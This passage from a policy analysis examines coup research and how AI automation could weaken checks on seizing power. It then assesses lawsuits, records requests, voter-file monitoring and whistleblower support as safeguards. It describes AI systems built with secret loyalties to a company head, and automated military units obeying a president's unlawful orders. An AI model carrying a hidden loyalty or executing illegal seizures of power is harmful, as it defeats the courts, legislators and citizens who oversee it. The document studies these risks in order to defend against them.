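Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is the main counterexample to Singh's view of protest. The plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had won. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) call it the first time in modern Turkish history that a civilian government could call on its own mass following to stop a coup. They also note that mid-level officers led the attempt, and that nobody can know how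 it would have gone under more senior ones. Its failure therefore also fits Singh's findings about rank.

Orbach has a clearer example of the power of belief. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo and assassinated political and military leaders. The army's leadership seemed divided until the emperor ordered it to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. Even the rebels considered his authority divine, and their senior allies abandoned them. Singh could reply that every officer knew from the order what the others would do, but officers could know this only because of what they already believed about the emperor.

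Loyalty also defeated a plot in one of Singh's own cases, Ghana's 1967 coup attempt. The Strategy Bridge points out that the plotters confused senior officers enough to discourage resistance, but loyal mid-level officers then arrested the plotters.

Coup research offers much less evidence about rich, long-established democracies. Good Authority reports that between 1950 and 2000, 80 percent of sub-Saharan African countries and 67 percent of Latin American ones had at least one coup attempt. Davidson acknowledges that such attempts are very rare in robust democracies. Singh's theory may well apply there, but there are few cases to test it on.

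### Dividing the armed forces

Rulers who fear a coup often divide their armed forces so that no commander can count on the rest. James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* describes how the rulers of Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria gave sensitive posts to relatives or members of their own tribe or sect, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another.

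Syria had eight coups between 1949 and 1970, according to Hale. Hafez al-Assad and then his son Bashar ruled for the next half-century, until rebels drove Bashar out in December 2024. Coup-proofing kept the army from overthrowing them but did nothing to limit what they could do. Democracy groups should therefore be careful about borrowing from this research, since a president planning a self-coup would also want to protect himself from the army.

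De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years to test counterbalancing, the practice of balancing the regular army with presidential guards, militarized police or militias. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who did this. She also used 16 case studies to examine why. A second force might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, but the main effect was to give some soldiers a reason to resist.

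Counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d'état*. Regular officers may resent the new force. A coup is also more likely to escalate into civil war when several armed forces exist, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). A reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Oslo peace institute PRIO had also found in separate research that counterbalancing did little to prevent coups.

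AI would change why counterbalancing works. Members of a presidential guard may fight a coup because they would lose their jobs, or worse, if it succeeded. A machine has no such motive, so its designers would have to instruct it to resist. Two automated forces might also look independent but run on the same company's software, and a single secret loyalty in that software could then give a plotter control of both. Making them independent would require different developers, separate commanders and separate ways to shut them down.

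The changeover from soldiers to machines could be dangerous too. Officers who expect to lose their commands would see an automated force as similar to the rival forces in De Bruin's data, and they would still command troops while it was being built. Nobody has tested whether her finding extends to this case, but it gives governments a reason to decide who will control automated units before replacing human ones.

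### What the coup records leave out

Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled one of the most widely used records of coups, drawing on 14 earlier datasets. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the record contains 475 attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 235 succeeded.

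This definition excludes several of the cases Forethought worries about most. A president who illegally extends his own power isn't unseating the executive, and the head of an AI company isn't part of the state. A secret loyalty isn't overt until someone uses it. The historical frequency of coups is therefore a poor guide to how often AI-enabled power grabs might happen.

We can learn more about presidents from research on democratic backsliding. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's *Backsliding* (2021) compared 16 countries, including Hungary, Venezuela and the United States. In their account, polarization helps a would-be autocrat win office, and a compliant legislative majority then lets him weaken the courts and other checks on his power. He does this in small steps, so his opponents struggle to agree on when to resist.

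Such a leader would still need a legislative majority for as long as he had to act through the law. AI would not automatically give him one, but it could help him in other ways. Davidson told AXRP that executive coups usually involve a long struggle in which both sides maneuver for advantage, so a leader with much better AI advisers than his opponents had could gain a great deal. Leaders also need an ideology or a plausible excuse to keep their human supporters, which limits how openly they can seize power. If AI systems did the supporters' work, leaders would need fewer excuses.

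### An illustration with ten army units

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much partial automation could matter. Suppose a president wants to impose martial law illegally and needs at least six of the army's ten units to comply. Each commander decides independently and complies with probability 0.3. The chance that six or more comply is the sum of C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10 − k) for k from 6 to 10, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of ten. The result is about 5 percent.

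If machines that always obey the president replace four of the units, he needs only two of the six remaining human units to comply. The chance that fewer than two comply is 0.7^6 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7^5, or about 42 percent, so he succeeds about 58 percent of the time, even though no commander has become more willing to break the law.

| Automated units that obey | Human units still needed | Chance of success |
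|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 of 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 19% |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 35% |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 58% |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 83% |
| 6 | none | 100% |

The danger is serious well before the army is fully automated, but it depends on how the machines behave. If the four automated units refused unlawful orders, the president would need all six human units, and his chance of success would fall to 0.3^6, or about 0.07 percent. Automation could therefore make this coup much harder than it would be with an entirely human army.

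Real commanders don't decide independently. If Singh is right, they watch one another and try to join the winner. In the extreme case, all the human commanders share one belief about who will win, so either all comply, with probability 0.3, or all refuse. The president then succeeds 30 percent of the time, with or without four obedient machines, because the human units still act together.

But the machines could change what the commanders believe. If seeing four units obey at once raised the commanders' shared probability of complying to 0.7, the president would succeed 70 percent of the time. Or suppose each commander would comply only after seeing three other units do so. In an all-human army nobody would go first, but four obedient machine units would lead all the commanders to comply. Similarly, a few units that publicly refused could lead others to refuse.

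He might not even need six active supporters. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of an automated force if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Inaction would favor whoever moved first, though designers might choose it because it seems neutral.

### What automation weakens

The findings least likely to hold are those that depend on people's ability to refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, soldiers entered the National Assembly. Many carried out their orders slowly and reluctantly, which machines programmed to clear the building would not have done. Citizens gathered outside, and lawmakers got into the chamber in time to vote against the decree. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it partly credited the vote to the citizens' resistance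 and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

Defection resembles refusal but can happen later, when people who have been serving a leader abandon him. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, President Joseph Estrada of the Philippines fell in 2001 after mass protests, when army commanders said they would no longer follow his orders. Protesters can appeal to a soldier's conscience or to his fear of being on the losing side, but a machine with a fixed loyalty would not respond to either appeal.

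Mass non-cooperation can make a country ungovernable even if the army stays loyal. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that eventually handed over power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They attribute much of the difference to the larger numbers of people who join nonviolent campaigns and the defections this encourages. A strike would have less effect if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

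All three checks would weaken gradually. For a long time, even a largely automated army would need people to maintain equipment, update software and approve some decisions. As their number fell, each refusal could matter more, but a leader would also have fewer people to bribe, threaten or replace. Protecting a few hundred technicians from dismissal might eventually do as much to prevent a coup as persuading thousands of soldiers to obey the constitution.

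Automation could also remove the fear of bloodshed that keeps many coups short. The officers Singh studied were unwilling to lose their soldiers in a fight against their own army. Commanders of machines would risk fewer of their own people and might be more willing to fight.

### What still works

Legitimacy would still matter while people were deciding who controlled the machines. During Japan's 1936 coup attempt, nearly everyone agreed that the emperor's order was final. An automated army would need an equally clear rule, such as obeying a court that finds a declaration of martial law unlawful. Developers, legislators and officers would be more likely to insist on that rule if they believed in the constitution. After a successful takeover, public disapproval would do much less to restrain the new ruler, who would need fewer people's cooperation.

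Divided control could also still protect against coups, provided that control over information was divided too. Turkey's plotters failed partly because they couldn't silence all the country's broadcasters, phones and social media. An army that relied on one AI system, as in Forethought's military scenario, would have a single source of information that plotters could capture. Separate communication channels would let officers check whether a coup had as much support as its plotters claimed.

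Early detection would matter more, because a coup would be harder to stop once it began. But coups are already hard to predict. Forecasters writing in The Conversation, who use machine learning, had ranked Gabon 47th in sub-Saharan Africa for coup risk in 2019. Troop movements aren't a reliable warning either, because plotters who coordinate well enough in advance can simply announce that they have taken power, according to a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

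Human plotters have to recruit other people, any of whom might report them. Hale writes that the middle-ranking officers behind Turkey's 1960 coup brought in four generals at a late stage. An AI-enabled coup might require fewer recruits, but it could leave other evidence, including unexplained changes to a model's training, unusual access to powerful systems, and contracts that give one official sole command.

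### Courts, parties and civil society

Some of the best evidence for the value of existing organizations comes from research on slower takeovers. In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), a study of democratic decline since 1900, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found that democracies were more resilient when courts placed strong constraints on the executive and when democratic institutions had been strong in the past. Economic development helped countries avoid decline, but didn't help them avoid collapse once decline had begun.

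Opponents' tactics can strengthen or weaken those constraints. Laura Gamboa's *Resisting Backsliding* (2022) compares Colombia under Álvaro Uribe with Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. Colombia's opposition mostly worked through elections, Congress and the courts, and in 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let Uribe seek a third term. In Venezuela, opponents supported a failed coup in 2002 and boycotted the 2005 legislative election. Chávez used the coup to justify removing his opponents from the army and the state oil company, and the boycott gave his allies control of the legislature. The comparison supports the work that rule-of-law groups already do, especially while judges are still independent.

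Parties can stop a leader they would normally support. In *How Democracies Die* (2018), Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that established parties protect democracy when they refuse to work with extremists, even when doing so hurts them. In South Korea, the 190 lawmakers who voted unanimously to end martial law included 18 members of Yoon's own party. Their votes weren't needed for a majority, but they made it harder to dismiss the result as an opposition maneuver.

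Civil society's effect is harder to isolate. The crowds outside the South Korean assembly helped, but so did the legislators who met within hours and the soldiers who held back. If machines had kept the lawmakers out, neither the crowd nor the court could easily have restored the assembly that night. Courts and legislatures can check an automated force only if its operators, or the machines themselves, follow their decisions.

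Legal work is therefore more useful early, while agency officials still obey court orders to change a contract or hand over documents. Winning a case may achieve nothing once a president controls machines that operate regardless of court rulings.

### A 27-country index

A pilot index of 27 countries is meant to measure how vulnerable each is to backsliding that AI makes worse. Its five components are economic inequality, the quality of public information, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarization. Higher scores mean less vulnerability. Denmark scored highest (86.2) and China lowest (28.6). The ten highest-scoring countries were all liberal democracies, and polarization was the weakest component for the top two-thirds of the list.

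The ranking is weak evidence that democracies are safe from AI-enabled power grabs. Only 29 of the indicators concern AI, while 88 measure the general health of a democracy. The index is also designed to penalize authoritarian states more than democracies with the same AI capabilities, so the high scores for liberal democracies partly reflect that design. Some positions also depend on how the components are averaged. New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores more than a simple average does.

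More importantly, the index does not yet measure whether a government's use of AI in the executive branch removes bureaucratic checks. A country could score well while giving its president sole command of an automated police force. Its creators want to address this gap. The index could usefully track who can change the instructions of military AI, whether legislators can inspect the systems, and how many people must approve their use.

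### Have coup scholars studied advanced AI?

Few coup scholars appear to have published work on advanced AI. De Bruin, Hiroi and Kaufman commented on the Forethought report, which shows some willingness to engage but doesn't show that they research the subject or endorse the report's conclusions. Singh's *Seizing Power* and De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* predate the current generation of AI systems. So far, most work applying coup research to AI comes from people in the dedicated field, such as Davidson, who applies Singh's theory.

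Chenoweth works on a related subject, protest movements' use of AI, through an Ash Center project, but that work doesn't answer what protesters could do against a ruler who no longer needed their cooperation. Forecasters who use machine learning to predict coups have relevant technical skills, but they study ordinary coups.

The effect of automation on coups depends heavily on how many units plotters need to take part and how many need only stand aside. If most successful plotters in the past needed only a few active units, a small automated force could be enough, and governments would need safeguards long before they had robot armies. Albrecht and colleagues already plan to add information about the organizational and material resources that plotters used. Coup scholars could also record which units joined, resisted or did nothing. This would be slow archival work, but historians and political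 scientists know how to do it, and it doesn't require learning how to train a model.

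## What lawsuits, election monitoring and anti-corruption work can reach

Litigators and election monitors need evidence of what a government or company is doing now. They have the best chance of getting it while an AI system is still passing through public steps such as a contract or a privacy notice. Lawsuits, scrutiny of contracts and support for whistleblowers can be useful at that stage. Records requests would reveal little about AI companies or secret military systems without new disclosure laws. Monitoring voter files is of little use outside elections. Model legislation is slow, but it could give outsiders new rights to information.

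### Lawsuits and the food-assistance case

Most suits against the US government challenge one action by one agency. The plaintiffs file a complaint in which they allege that the agency broke a particular law, and can ask for an emergency order while the case continues. The agency usually has to produce the documents behind its decision. A judge then rules on whether the decision was lawful, and the losing side can appeal.

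Protect Democracy's case over food-assistance data went through most of these steps without reaching a final ruling. The group filed the suit on 22 May 2025, 16 days after the Department of Agriculture demanded the data from state agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Pallek v. Rollins*. The group's own list of projects dates the suit to July 2025, when it amended the complaint. The plaintiffs were four people who received the benefits, the anti-hunger group MAZON and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). They argued that the department had ignored federal laws on privacy and paperwork.

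Within two weeks, the suit led a senior official to swear that the department had not collected the data and would follow privacy law before it did, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Trump Administration Backs Off Illegal Demand for SNAP Data* (2025). The plaintiffs withdrew their request for an emergency order. But on 23 June the department published the privacy notice it had omitted, then renewed the demand. The judge refused a second request for an emergency order in July. Both sides finished their written arguments in September, but the docket lists no ruling on them before the parties agreed to dismiss the case on 29 June 2026.

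A separate suit by states did better. In October 2025, a San Francisco judge barred the department from cutting off money to the states that sued. The department sent new letters in December and claimed that the order did not cover them, so the states had to go back to court. In February 2026 the judge ruled for the states again, protecting 21 states and the District of Columbia, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts over states' refusal*.

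By then most other states had handed over their data, as the Associated Press reported in *A judge says she'll rule that the US still cannot force states* (2026). A court can order an agency to destroy data, but outsiders will struggle to confirm that no copy remains. They would have the same trouble with an AI system already trained on the records. An early order that stops the transfer is therefore much more useful than a later order to undo it.

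Court orders also increasingly protect only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court sharply limited nationwide injunctions. Judges can still set aside an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies make decisions, but how widely those rulings apply varies. In June 2026, for example, food-assistance recipients won a ruling against federal approval of bans on buying soda and candy with their benefits. The ruling came about three months after they sued but covered only their five states, according to CBS News' *Trump administration can't block SNAP recipients in 5 states from buying soda*.

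### Who can sue, and when

To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant's action caused it, and that a court order would probably help. Someone who only fears that a president might one day misuse AI does not have standing.

The League of Women Voters met these conditions in a case about a federal database called SAVE. The Department of Homeland Security had long used SAVE to check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. In May 2025 the department connected SAVE to Social Security records, extended it to citizens born in the United States, and let states check long lists of voters at once. The League and EPIC sued that September. Their lead lawyer before the Supreme Court came from the anti-corruption group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (docket *No. 26A308*).

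To show that it could sue on its members' behalf, the League pointed to two members, in Louisiana and Virginia, who had applied for Social Security numbers before they became citizens. Government records still listed both as noncitizens, and both states had agreed to check their voter lists against SAVE. In Texas, officials had already made some members prove their citizenship and had canceled some registrations.

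The government replied that the states, not SAVE, had removed these voters. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found this argument unlikely to succeed because states predictably act on the answers they get from SAVE. The same reasoning could help someone who lost a license or a benefit after an official followed an AI system's advice.

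The case also shows how long a plaintiff may have to wait for an injury a court will recognize. The trial judge refused emergency relief in November 2025 because the League had not shown irreparable harm. Texas then began canceling registrations. On 22 June 2026, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) set aside the new version of SAVE. The lawsuit had also brought out internal DHS reviews from 2025 that described the system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act, and that outsiders might otherwise never have seen.

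About three months later, on 25 September, the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order by six votes to three, saying the groups' claims "likely lack merit", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the court had ruled on laws it had never interpreted, without full briefing or oral argument, as Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*. Federal law bars states from mass removals of voters within 90 days of a federal election, so the decision could do only limited damage before the midterms. People might have no such temporary protection from a database of their political opinions.

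Researchers who study AI-enabled power grabs would have more trouble suing than the League did. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance program they believed would collect their communications. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the challengers could not show that the harm was "certainly impending". Months later, Snowden's leaks gave the ACLU the evidence it needed for its phone-records suit. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court held that a group cannot gain standing to sue just by spending money to investigate and oppose a policy.

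New disclosure laws could make standing easier to establish. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for campaign information that they believed the law required a group to publish. In the SAVE case, EPIC's *LWV Combined Reply and Opp to DHS Motion to Dismiss* (2026) similarly claimed informational and procedural injuries from violations of the rules for matching government records. Sooknanan instead based standing on the League and its Texas affiliate. But a law that entitled the public to know which officials could command a government AI system might let a watchdog sue when an agency refused to disclose this.

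A case must also be ripe, meaning the dispute cannot depend too heavily on events that may never happen. Standing and ripeness often overlap. In March 2026, Trump ordered the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on a federal list of voters. A judge blocked the order after states sued. In *Trump v. California*, the Supreme Court (2026) considered whether states could challenge directives to federal agencies that did not directly bind the states.

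The Supreme Court lifted the block on Trump's mail voting executive order in August. Its unsigned opinion left open whether the government's later steps would be lawful, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that states already faced a concrete threat of enforcement, as JURIST reported in *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026). In early September a federal judge blocked the order for the midterms, according to Rivas's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid* (2026). A group that loses because it sued too soon may therefore get another chance within weeks, but it cannot count on that if the president needs only a few days to finish what he is doing.

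### Records requests

A group that doesn't have enough evidence to sue can ask for records. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents from a federal agency, which normally has 20 working days to decide whether to release them, though agencies often take much longer. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can go to court without showing any injury beyond the missing documents.

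In 2019 EPIC sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was shaping military AI policy by advising Congress and the president. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to it. A judge disagreed that December, and in June 2020, less than a year after EPIC sued, he ruled that the commission also had to hold open meetings. As a result, the public learned more about who was advising the government.

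The Freedom of Information Act does not cover companies. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a federally funded private group's research data were not agency records because no agency had obtained them. Agencies can also withhold classified documents and confidential business information. A request might therefore produce an AI contract that shows the price and the supplier's name but has the terms about whose orders the system follows blacked out. Still, requests cost little to file, and a group that is refused at least learns which document to ask Congress for.

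The Privacy Act offers another early warning. When an agency creates or changes a system of records on individuals, it must publish a notice describing the records, who will use them and why, and which official is responsible. It must allow at least 30 days for comment on any new use. DHS launched the new SAVE without such a notice and published one only after a hearing in the League's case. A group that reads these notices every week could spot an agency combining tax, health and police records for an AI system. But the agency doesn't have to disclose in the notice how the AI makes decisions or whose orders take priority.

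### Monitoring voter files and ballots

Protect Democracy's VoteShield relies on records that are already public. Its founders built it after reports in 2017 that Russian hackers had targeted state voter databases. As Protect Democracy's *VoteShield and BallotShield* (2021) explains, the software takes a new copy of a state's voter file every week or month and compares it with earlier copies, record by record. If a state normally has about 6,000 changes of address a week and suddenly has 60,000, the software alerts Protect Democracy's analysts and the election officials who work with the group. They then look for an innocent explanation, and officials can correct a real error before people vote.

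A patient attacker would be harder to catch. Suppose a state averages 6,000 address changes a week, with a standard deviation of 500, and the software sends an alert at three standard deviations above average, or 7,500. An attacker who falsely changed 400 addresses a week would raise the average to only 6,400, and after 25 weeks would have altered 10,000 records, probably without triggering an alert. But if all 400 were in a county that normally had 100 changes a week, the county's total would rise fivefold, which would expose the attack. VoteShield therefore compares figures for individual areas and groups of voters as well as statewide totals.

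In 2020 the group monitored voter files in 19 states. It also launched BallotShield, which tracks requests for mail ballots and their return. BallotShield's data showed that one large jurisdiction was processing applications unusually slowly. State officials sent help, and a backlog of more than 10,000 unmailed ballots fell almost to zero.

Another of the group's examples is weaker evidence that VoteShield can detect errors. A jurisdiction had wrongly marked nearly 100,000 voters as inactive, but VoteShield learned of the error from the state's top election official. VoteShield confirmed that the voters regained active status, and 31 percent of them went on to vote. These are the group's own accounts of its successes, so they can't show how many problems it missed.

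Researchers can also use the data to test official policy. In *The Inaccuracy of the Supplemental Process in Identifying Movers*, VoteShield researchers Swift and Loving used changes to more than 35.5 million voter records to study how accurately states identify people who have moved. This work depends on public access to voter files, which VoteShield co-founder Quinn Raymond defends in *Why is voter registration data public?* (2026).

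VoteShield could help if a leader used AI to remove opponents from the voter rolls, but it would not detect obedient soldiers or a compromised model. Its method of comparing snapshots has wider uses. For example, civilian federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. A group could compare each year's inventory with federal staffing figures and contract records to find agencies that were cutting the people who approve sensitive decisions while buying software to do their jobs. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, so this comparison would miss the systems most useful in a coup.

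### Contracts, conflicts of interest and whistleblowers

Anti-corruption groups usually start with public contract notices and senior officials' financial disclosures. They look for a bidder who wrote the requirements, an official who owns shares in a supplier, or a contract that only one company could win. They can then complain to an inspector general, alert Congress or publish what they found. US law makes it a crime for most executive-branch officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but exempts the president and vice president.

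The Pentagon's JEDI contract shows how lawsuits and investigations can expose officials' misconduct. In 2018 the Pentagon sought a single supplier for up to $10 billion of cloud computing, partly to bring AI to its forces. Oracle sued, alleging that officials who had worked on the project had ties to Amazon. The courts found problems with those officials' conduct but upheld the Pentagon's conclusion that it had not affected the competition. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that one official had lied about or failed to disclose his job negotiations with Amazon.

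The same inquiry examined whether Trump had improperly influenced the award, which had gone to Microsoft. It could not reach a firm conclusion because White House lawyers invoked executive privilege, and Pentagon witnesses then did not answer questions about their communications with the White House. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, after nearly three years of disputes. The disputes lasted long enough to stop a bad purchase, but the inquiry learned least about the president, who would be the most important suspect in a self-coup.

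An anti-corruption group usually can't sue over a contract as Oracle did, because it wasn't seeking the contract itself. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that even an AI company with a product to sell could not challenge an intelligence agency's handling of a computer-vision project, because the company was neither an actual nor a prospective bidder for the contract in dispute. Watchdogs therefore need a losing bidder, a congressional committee or an inspector general to act on what they find.

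Whistleblowers can supply evidence that no public document contains. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, reported that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper oversight. The Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, sent his disclosure to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects employees who report wrongdoing. The Social Security Administration said it knew of no breach. Borges left within days, saying the agency had made it impossible for him to continue.

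A group like this can help an employee work out which facts are classified, who may lawfully receive them and how to prove retaliation. It cannot guarantee that he keeps his job. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel in February 2025, so whistleblowers may have to rely more on Congress and the courts. Support is most useful before an employee copies a document or speaks to a reporter, because a mistake in doing either can expose him to prosecution.

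### Model legislation

Groups write model laws because sympathetic legislators often lack the time or expertise to draft their own. A group writes the text, finds sponsors from more than one party, answers objections at hearings and then offers the result to other states. Wisconsin's 2024 law on AI in political advertisements, which Protect Democracy calls a logical first step, shows that states can agree on a simple duty to disclose AI. However, telling voters that a video is fake is much easier than telling them whose orders a military system follows.

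California went further in 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and to summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects some employees who report serious dangers. But its definition of catastrophic risk centers on incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a hidden loyalty in a model might not count if nobody had used it yet.

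States generally can't regulate the federal government's operations, so rules for the president or the armed forces have to come from Congress. States can still set terms for the AI that their own agencies and police buy. That would protect state governments and give Congress tested wording to copy.

### How the tools do in three scenarios

Forethought's three risk factors suggest three tests. In each, an outside group would want to act before the system was powerful enough to ignore a court.

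| Tool | A president replaces officials with obedient AI | A company sells secretly loyal AI | A military office keeps the strongest AI to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Useful early | Of little use without an insider | Of little use |
| Records requests | Useful early | Need new disclosure laws | Need new disclosure laws |
| Voter-file and ballot monitoring | Useful early if he tampers with elections | Of little use | Of little use |
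| Contract and ethics scrutiny | Useful early | Needs new disclosure laws | Needs new disclosure laws |
| Whistleblower support | Useful early | Useful early | Useful early, through official channels |
| Model legislation | Useful early | Useful early | Useful early, but only in Congress |

#### A president replaces officials with obedient AI

Suppose a president tells agencies to use AI to replace the officials who choose targets for tax audits, approve grants and review surveillance requests. In one of Forethought's scenarios, he insists that the AI put his directives first and carry out only minimal legal checks, and some officials resign in protest. Outsiders would see the resignations, the layoffs and many of the contracts, but probably not the AI's instructions for handling conflicts between the president's wishes and the law.

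Dismissed employees have an obvious injury, but they must first take many of their claims to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president appoints. People who lose a grant or a benefit can often go to court sooner. They might rely on *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which the Supreme Court held that the official responsible for a decision must consider the evidence himself, although assistants may help. They could also cite *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), which requires the government to properly appoint anyone who exercises significant federal authority. A lawyer could make the new argument that software can't hold a federal office, but the government would reply that a human official still signs the decisions.

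Ripeness would be a problem for a lawsuit over the president's general order. In July 2025, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court let the administration keep planning mass layoffs. It thought the order was probably lawful but expressed no view on any agency's plan. Groups therefore need plaintiffs and draft complaints ready for when an agency announces exactly whom it will replace and with what.

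If they won, a court could suspend the system, require a human to review its decisions or order the agency to reconsider individual cases. Getting the old officials back would be harder. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had unlawfully fired inspectors general, but she declined to reinstate them, partly because he could lawfully remove them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

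An emergency order might take days or weeks. In the food-assistance case, a court granted a pause in less than two weeks. A full ruling could easily take nine months, as it did for the League, and higher courts might suspend it. The ACLU of Idaho needed about four years to get a ruling that the state's Medicaid formula violated due process. A president might finish replacing the officials well before then.

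#### A company sells secretly loyal AI

Suppose the head of an AI company has secretly made the systems it sells to the government loyal to himself. Outsiders could see that an agency had bought the systems and could read whatever the company chose to publish about them. But they would have no reason to suspect a hidden loyalty unless an employee spoke up or a tester with deep access found it.

A constitutional lawsuit against the company would probably fail, because the US Constitution's protections for speech, privacy and due process mostly limit the government. Lawyers call this the state-action rule. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court listed a few exceptions in which a private body counts as part of the state, including when it performs a function that traditionally only the government performs, when the government compels it to act, and when it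 acts jointly with the government. A company that plants the loyalty while deceiving the government fits none of these three. People whom the police wrongly detained with the system's help could sue the police, but they might never learn why the system flagged them.

Fraud law offers a better route. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company cheats it, and keep part of any money recovered. The Supreme Court has held that such a person has standing because the government in effect assigns them its injury. An engineer who knew that her company had sold the government a compromised system as a secure one could bring such a case, and a whistleblower group could find her a lawyer.

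These cases stay secret for at least 60 days, and often more than a year, while the Justice Department investigates. A court could make the company pay three times the government's losses plus penalties. That would not remove the system's loyalty, but the evidence might persuade the government to stop using the system. The department can take over a case and ask the judge to dismiss it, so a company that had secretly allied itself with the president might escape. Such suits are also legally uncertain, because a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that they are unconstitutional.

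State attorneys general can sue companies without proving state action. In 2026, Washington's attorney general sued a company that processes food-assistance payments, and the company agreed not to give the federal government data on more than a million residents, according to the Lynnwood Times' *SNAP vendor agrees to not disclose SNAP recipient data to USDA* (2026). Washington knew about the disclosure it was suing to prevent, but to sue over a hidden loyalty in an AI model, a state would first need the right to inspect the model. It could include that right in its own AI contracts without waiting for Congress.

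#### A military office keeps the strongest AI to itself

Suppose instead that a few officers keep the military's best planning and hacking systems to themselves. A watchdog might notice a large contract and ask which offices had access. The Pentagon could withhold classified records and, in some cases, refuse to confirm or deny that they existed. No member of the public would have an obvious injury to sue over until the officers used the systems against someone.

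Even a plaintiff with a good claim could lose because of the state secrets privilege. Since *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government can withhold evidence from a court if revealing it would create a reasonable danger to national security. The judge may dismiss the case if it cannot safely continue without that evidence. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over internet surveillance in March 2015 with the ACLU's help. It won an appeal on standing in 2017 but lost on state secrets in 2021. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2023, so it ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

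Courts are also reluctant to decide who should have access to secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said these judgments belong mainly to the executive branch. A judge is therefore unlikely to order the officers to share their systems with another part of the military, let alone with a civil-liberties group.

Congress has more power to find out, but it can also be slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after a court fight and a change of president. A law requiring regular reports would avoid some of that delay. Presidents already have to tell congressional leaders about covert operations. Advocates could draft a similar requirement for presidents to tell congressional leaders of both parties which advanced AI systems the military has, who can use them and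 who can change their instructions.

Until such a law exists, an insider would probably be the best source of information. Intelligence employees can report urgent concerns to an inspector general, who is supposed to help get them to Congress. The law also protects service members who make lawful reports to Congress or an inspector general. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used the official channel to report Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint, but the inspector general told Congress that it existed. Congress received it on 25 September, about six weeks after the officer filed it. An outside group could help an officer in the same position find a lawyer with a security clearance, and could press the congressional committees to ask for the complaint if it stalled.

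## How civil-liberties groups responded to the 2026 dispute over military use of AI

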